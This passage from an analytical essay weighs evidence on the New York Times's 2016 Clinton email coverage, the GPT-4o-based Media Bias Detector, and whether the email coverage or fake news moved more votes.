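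The Times did give figures in October 2024, in a statement published by the news site Semafor (Tani, 2024, *The New York Times, under fire from Democrats, responds*). It was answering Media Matters for America, a liberal watchdog, not Watts and Rothschild. Media Matters had complained that newspapers gave far less space to newly unsealed evidence about Trump and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 than to Clinton's emails. The Times replied that it had produced more than 2,600 articles and other items on the attack and its aftermath, compared with 300 news and opinion articles on Clinton's server and emails since 2015.

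Those totals are a reasonable answer to the charge that the paper neglected January 6. They are of little use for judging the 2016 coverage, because a nine-year total does not show how many stories ran in the last days of the campaign or where the paper placed them. The statement itself describes the news after the Comey letter as having developed in a "more compressed time frame".

The Times had a better argument when it called the focus on print misleading, since its audience is overwhelmingly digital. Sulzberger had told Remnick that The Daily reaches far more people than the front page does. This objection barely affects Watts and Rothschild's finding about policy, because policy was an even smaller share of the website's coverage, but it does weaken their point about the emails, since they give no separate count of email stories online. Media Matters' president, Angelo Carusone, replied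 to Tani that front pages reveal editors' priorities and that the Times itself promotes pictures of them at major moments. He has a point, but front pages don't show what most Times readers saw.

### The 2022 midterms

After the 2022 congressional elections, Watts, Rothschild and three co-authors studied the Times's front page again and added the Washington Post's. In *Warped Front Pages*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, they report that the Times ran 219 front-page articles on domestic politics between 1 September and election day. By what they call a generous interpretation, ten of these (4.6%) explained policy in any detail. The Post ran 215, of which four (1.9%) discussed policy. The 2016 figure for the Times, 7%, is a share of campaign articles, so it isn't directly comparable, but policy was scarce in 2022 even without Trump on the ballot.

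Their attempt to measure which party the coverage favoured is less convincing. They used exit polls to decide which subjects mattered most to each party's voters, and classed crime, inflation and immigration as Republican topics, and abortion and gun policy as Democratic ones. The Times ran 37 front-page articles on Republican topics and seven on Democratic ones, while the Post ran 20 and 15. But voters of both parties pay higher prices, and an article on inflation does not necessarily help Republicans. The researchers also complain that the Times made inflation seem historically bad when it was not, but American consumer prices had risen by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in four decades.

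Their most contested judgement is that "any claims to objectivity are a convenient fiction". They were responding partly to *Journalism’s Essential Value* (Sulzberger, 2023), an essay the same magazine had published that May. As evidence, they note that the two papers' front-page stories overlapped by only about a third. This shows that facts alone do not determine what goes on a front page. It does not refute Sulzberger, who told Remnick that objectivity is a process for correcting the biases everyone has and does not require a journalist to be a blank slate.

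Sulzberger's process can help a reporter get a story right, but it does not help an editor decide whether that story should be the tenth on the same subject that week. The critics, meanwhile, are inconsistent. They say that publishers' choices "are not wrong, per se", but warn that readers will be misinformed unless newspapers examine those choices. That warning makes sense only if some front pages inform people better than others, and the critics call that kind of standard a fiction.

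Rothschild, Watts and their co-authors defended the use of front pages partly with Nielsen data showing that 32% of web sessions starting on the Times's homepage never reached another section or article. That is a reason to study the homepage, which differs from the printed front page, and their next project studied it.

### The Media Bias Detector

Haider and colleagues described the Media Bias Detector in Science Advances in September 2026. The system visits news publishers' homepages five times a day and ranks the articles by prominence, based on their position, headline size and any pictures. It began with ten publishers, including the Times, CNN, Fox News and Breitbart, and now covers 21.

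GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, then labels the 20 most prominent articles from each visit. It assigns every article one topic and one narrower subtopic from a fixed list. It also scores each article's political lean from −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican) and its tone from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive). The model writes a short analysis before giving each score, which makes the scores more consistent and lets people examine the reasoning. Each sentence also has separate labels for whether it is a fact, an opinion or a quotation, and for which party it mentions.

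People check a random sample of the labels every day. In a more thorough test, three people independently assigned topics to 512 articles. They scored 0.67 for agreement with one another, and the model scored 0.65 for agreement with them, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three doctoral students in communication also rated the lean of 50 articles. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with one another and 0.80 with the model's. The model therefore agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For some labels that agreement is not very high, and on the tone of single sentences both scores were only about 0.5.

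Among more than 140,000 articles from 2024, horse-race stories outnumbered articles on all policy topics combined by more than four to one. This extends Watts and Rothschild's complaint about the Times to ten publishers and a whole election year. But each article gets only one subtopic, so an article that began with a poll and went on to compare tax plans could not count as both horse-race and policy coverage. Articles labelled "policy" are also not necessarily good. Breitbart, a hyperpartisan site, supplied a notable share of them through its heavy coverage of immigration, which raised the score on a measure that Watts and Rothschild had used to criticise the Times.

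Haider and colleagues also found that headlines leaned slightly more Republican than the articles beneath them, especially in business news. They argue that the brevity of headlines cannot explain this, because tone did not shift in the same way. The human check on lean is less reassuring here because it used whole articles and measured correlation, which can be high even if a model scores everything a little too far in one direction. If GPT-4o scores headlines slightly too Republican but not full articles, that could produce the same gap.

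The researchers do not give publishers a bias score, because that would require knowing what unbiased coverage looks like. They accept that the four-to-one ratio does not show how much policy coverage there should have been. The system also cannot detect false balance within an article, because an article that treats a weak case and a strong one as equals looks neutral. It excludes television, where Americans get most of their news, and it does not measure what readers learned or how they voted.

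It also can't yet test the claims about 2016, because its data begin in January 2024. Haider and colleagues plan to extend the record backwards using the Internet Archive's saved copies of homepages. If they reach October 2016, they could answer the Times's objection to print counts by showing how prominently its website displayed the email stories.

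## Did the email coverage change more votes than fake news did?

Watts and Rothschild wrote in CJR that the Comey letter, through its effect on undecided voters, "could very well have tipped the election", while fake news was unlikely to have had much impact. They measured neither effect, and a record of what newspapers printed cannot show whether the coverage changed any votes. Their comparison holds only if the email coverage reached voters, worsened their view of Clinton and changed enough votes to matter, and if fake news changed fewer.

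### What people remembered

The email story almost certainly reached voters. From 11 July to 18 September 2016, Gallup and researchers at the University of Michigan and Georgetown University asked about 500 adults a day what they had recently read, seen or heard about each candidate. In more than 30,000 interviews, "email" was the most common word about Clinton in eight of the ten weeks. The exceptions were the week of the Democratic convention and the week after she fell ill with pneumonia. What people mentioned about Trump kept changing, from his insults to a dead soldier's family to his trip to Mexico. By election day, emails had ranked first or second for Clinton in 13 of 18 weeks, according to Gallup's *What We Learned From the People in the 2016 Election* (2020).

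In *Words That Matter* (Brookings, 2020), a book about the project, the researchers argue that public attention to Clinton's emails began long before the Comey letter. The Times had broken the story of her private email account in 2015, and people had it in mind before the campaign was under way. Other news about her displaced it for a while, and then it came back.

The researchers call the effect on Clinton's prospects "readily apparent", but what people remember hearing is weak evidence of how they voted. Republicans recalled hearing more about Clinton than Democrats did, and most Republicans were never going to vote for her. The researchers also think the email stories may have sustained old doubts about her rather than created new ones.

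### From the front page to the voter

Reminding voters of old doubts can still lose a candidate votes. Agenda setting often goes with priming, which affects the issues people consider when they choose a candidate. Neither requires anyone to believe something false. Voters who disapprove of how Clinton handled her emails but like her health policy might vote differently depending on which they have been hearing about.

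*Words That Matter* argues that it is easier to shift people's preferences by changing the subject than by telling them whom to support. It also argues that repetition matters because persuadable voters pay less attention to politics and tend to notice only stories that run heavily for a long time. People who follow politics closely see most of the political news, but they have usually made up their minds. Budak and colleagues similarly report that even fleeting media effects may require sustained repetition. On this reasoning, an email story that ran for more than a year had a much better chance of reaching persuadable voters than a hoax that was popular for a few days.

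It is harder to show that the Times was responsible. Watts and Rothschild credited the newspaper with "singular influence on public debates", but their 2020 study found that Americans spend more than five times as long on television news as on online news. According to Gentzkow (2020), 57% of people considered television (cable, network or local) their most important source of news about the 2016 election, while 15% chose websites, 14% social media and 8% print. The Times's choices could have affected most voters only if other outlets followed its lead.

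There is little evidence that the email coverage changed more votes than fake news did. The Times did put Clinton's private email account on the agenda in 2015, but it did this with a scoop, and the complaint about 2016 is that it ran too many follow-ups. In *How News and Social Media Shape American Voters*, Grossmann (2020) interviewed Jonathan Ladd, one of the *Words That Matter* researchers. Ladd said that tracking a few major newspapers used to be a reasonable way to study agenda setting, because local television news reflected the same stories. His team did not find such a simple pattern in 2016. They followed major newspapers, political journalists' tweets and a random sample of tweets about the candidates, and emails were much less dominant in all three than in people's memories.

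Ladd suggests that people may have remembered the story because they already distrusted Clinton, or that they may have heard it from sources his team did not measure, such as Fox News, talk radio and Facebook. Hal Roberts, who worked on the Harvard sentence count, told Grossmann that about 20% of voters named Fox News as their main source of news, far more than named any other outlet.

Ladd's finding and the Harvard count of 65,000 sentences about emails could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Emails could easily have been the most common of the few subjects the Harvard researchers searched for and still have been a modest part of everything newspapers published about Clinton.

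Watts and Rothschild could reply that their argument does not depend on other outlets following the Times. They also treat the Times as typical of the mainstream press, and if other outlets made the same choices independently, voters got the same lopsided picture. This version of the argument is better, but it requires evidence about television, which neither the front pages nor the sentence count provides. It also leaves the Times with less of the blame, because Fox News would have covered the Comey letter whatever the Times put on its front page.

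### The last eleven days

Most estimates of lost votes concern the Comey letter. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, concluded that Clinton would "almost certainly" have become president without it, as Mediaite reported. In FiveThirtyEight's model, her lead was nearly six points before the letter and about three a week later.

Nate Cohn disputed this in The Upshot's *A 2016 Review*. The Upshot is part of the Times, which had reasons to welcome his conclusion, but his argument depends on the dates of polls, which anyone can check. If a pollster finishes interviewing before the letter but publishes after it, a drop in Clinton's support looks like a result of the letter when it cannot be. Cohn's own Florida poll, which finished the night before the letter and came out two days after it, put Trump four points ahead. A national poll by ABC News and the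 Washington Post, conducted over the same period, showed that Clinton's lead had fallen to two points, from 12 after the third debate.

None of the 16 national polls that began on or after 23 October and finished before the letter gave Clinton a six-point lead. Silver's starting point was therefore probably too high, and three points is probably too large an estimate of the letter's effect. Cohn accepts that the letter might have been decisive, but adds that in such a close election "anything and everything could have plausibly been decisive".

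A committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, examined the question. In its 2017 report, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues averaged five national tracking polls and found that Clinton's lead had begun to shrink by 24 or 25 October. Because the polls took several days to carry out, the decline may have begun two days earlier.

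They also analysed all the national polls since 1 September, allowing for the existing trend and for differences in method. The analysis showed an immediate drop of about two points after the letter, but the drop did not last until election day. They concluded that the evidence for a decisive effect was mixed at best. As they point out, nobody can observe how the race would have gone without the letter.

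Wang (2016), in *The Comey effect*, is much more confident. He found a four-point swing to Trump that coincided with the letter, and thought that about half of it lasted. But in his original graph the swing appeared to start before the letter. He then shifted the whole line later by three days, because each poll covers several days, and called the correction "a bit of a kludge". The dispute is about whether Clinton's slide began a few days before the letter or just after it, so a rough three-day correction could easily change the answer.

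The political scientists Costas Panagopoulos and Aaron Weinschenk reached the opposite conclusion in the Star Tribune. Their model of 130 days of national polls showed only a small drop after the letter, which could have been chance. But they also found no effect from the Access Hollywood tape, in which Trump boasted about groping women, though Kennedy and colleagues thought it had noticeably affected the race. With so little data, the model may be unable to detect a shift of a point or two.

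There is better evidence that many voters decided late. In exit polls in Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, between 11% and 15% of voters said they had decided in the final week. These voters favoured Trump by 11 points in Michigan, 17 in Florida and Pennsylvania, and 29 in Wisconsin. According to Kennedy and colleagues, Clinton might have won Florida and Wisconsin if they had split evenly. Those two states would have taken her from 232 electoral votes to 271, one more than she needed. But the exit polls do not show why late deciders chose Trump, and some may have been Republicans who hesitated before returning to their party.

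Even an accurate estimate of the letter's effect would not isolate the effect of the press, because Comey sent the letter and Trump's campaign had good reason to publicise it. Watts and Rothschild object only to the amount of coverage, so they need to estimate how the vote would have differed with proportionate coverage, perhaps three front-page stories in those six days instead of ten, rather than with no coverage.

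Wang's figures give a sense of how large the effect of the extra coverage would have had to be. He thinks the letter took about two points off Clinton's lead for good. She lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each, and winning all three would have made her president. The widest of those margins was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. If the two points applied equally in every state, the extra coverage would have had to cause nearly 40% of the damage to cost her the election:

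0.77 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.39

That is possible, because the story dominated the news for much of that week, but no one has measured it. If the drop faded, as Kennedy and colleagues found, the extra coverage probably lost Clinton fewer votes. But polls from the last eleven days cannot show how many votes she had already lost because of the earlier email coverage.

### How many votes did fake news move?

Watts and Rothschild took their estimate for fake news from Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*. The two economists collected 156 false election stories. Facebook users had shared the pro-Trump ones 30 million times and the pro-Clinton ones 7.6 million times. The economists then surveyed 1,200 people after the election. About 15% recalled seeing each of the main fake headlines, but about 14% recalled headlines that the economists had made up for the survey. They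 used the difference to estimate that the average adult had seen and remembered 1.14 fake stories.

To turn this into votes, they borrowed another study's finding that one additional television campaign advert changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story is as persuasive as an advert, the effect is:

1.14 × 0.02 ≈ 0.023 percentage points

Watts and Rothschild's remark that fake news would have needed roughly 30 times as much influence to decide the election is about right, because Trump's margin in Wisconsin was about 34 times as large as the estimated effect of fake news. Chicago Booth's *Did Fake News Swing the Election for Trump?* puts the figure at 36.

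The comparison with adverts is a guess, as Allcott and Gentzkow acknowledge. The false story that the pope had endorsed Trump was far more surprising, to anyone who believed it, than a typical advert. The calculation also leaves out stories that people scrolled past or forgot, and stories missing from the database. But it counts readers who did not believe what they read, and many readers of pro-Trump stories already supported him. Allcott and Gentzkow do not say whether fake news decided the election.

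Better data exist for Russian accounts on Twitter. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched the feeds of 1,496 Americans with their survey answers to check whether those who saw more Russian posts changed their minds. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

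Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between these posts and changes in attitudes or votes. Their central estimate was a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% range from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a 0.78-point rise among them would be about 0.16 points across all adults. The study cannot prove that the posts had no effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to see them. It also doesn't cover Facebook or the hacked emails, which journalists helped bring to voters.

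Richard Gunther, Paul Beck and Erik Nisbet of Ohio State University found a much larger effect. They asked people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 about three false stories, including the pope's endorsement and a claim that Clinton had approved weapons sales to Islamic State. In The Conversation's *Could “fake news” have helped determine the outcome*, they report that 89% of those who believed none of the stories voted for Clinton, compared with 61% of those who believed one and 17% of those who believed two or three. According to the Daily Herald, they estimated that belief in fake news lost her roughly 4% of Obama's supporters, which would have been more than enough to decide the election.

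That estimate doesn't hold up well. Fake news may have turned some Obama voters against Clinton, but people who had already turned against her would also have been more likely to believe bad stories about her. Believing a story also doesn't show that someone got it from a fake news site, since they could have heard the same claim from a politician or a friend. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people saw, since some people "remembered" headlines that Allcott and Gentzkow had invented.

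The evidence about what voters remembered has similar problems, and it does not entirely favour Watts and Rothschild. *Words That Matter* reports that Republicans were somewhat more likely to remember what fake stories had claimed about Clinton than what traditional news had reported about her. If voters' memory of the emails is evidence that the coverage influenced them, then by the same reasoning fake news influenced at least Republicans.

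Watts and Rothschild also applied the advert comparison only to fake news. If a news story about the emails persuades people as much as one advert does, each voter would have had to take in about 39 more of them than proportionate coverage would have supplied to shift the vote by Trump's margin in Wisconsin:

0.77 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 39

Ten front-page stories in six days fall far short of that. Someone who watched cable news every evening might have reached 39 over the whole campaign, but we can't tell from the Times's front page how many people did.
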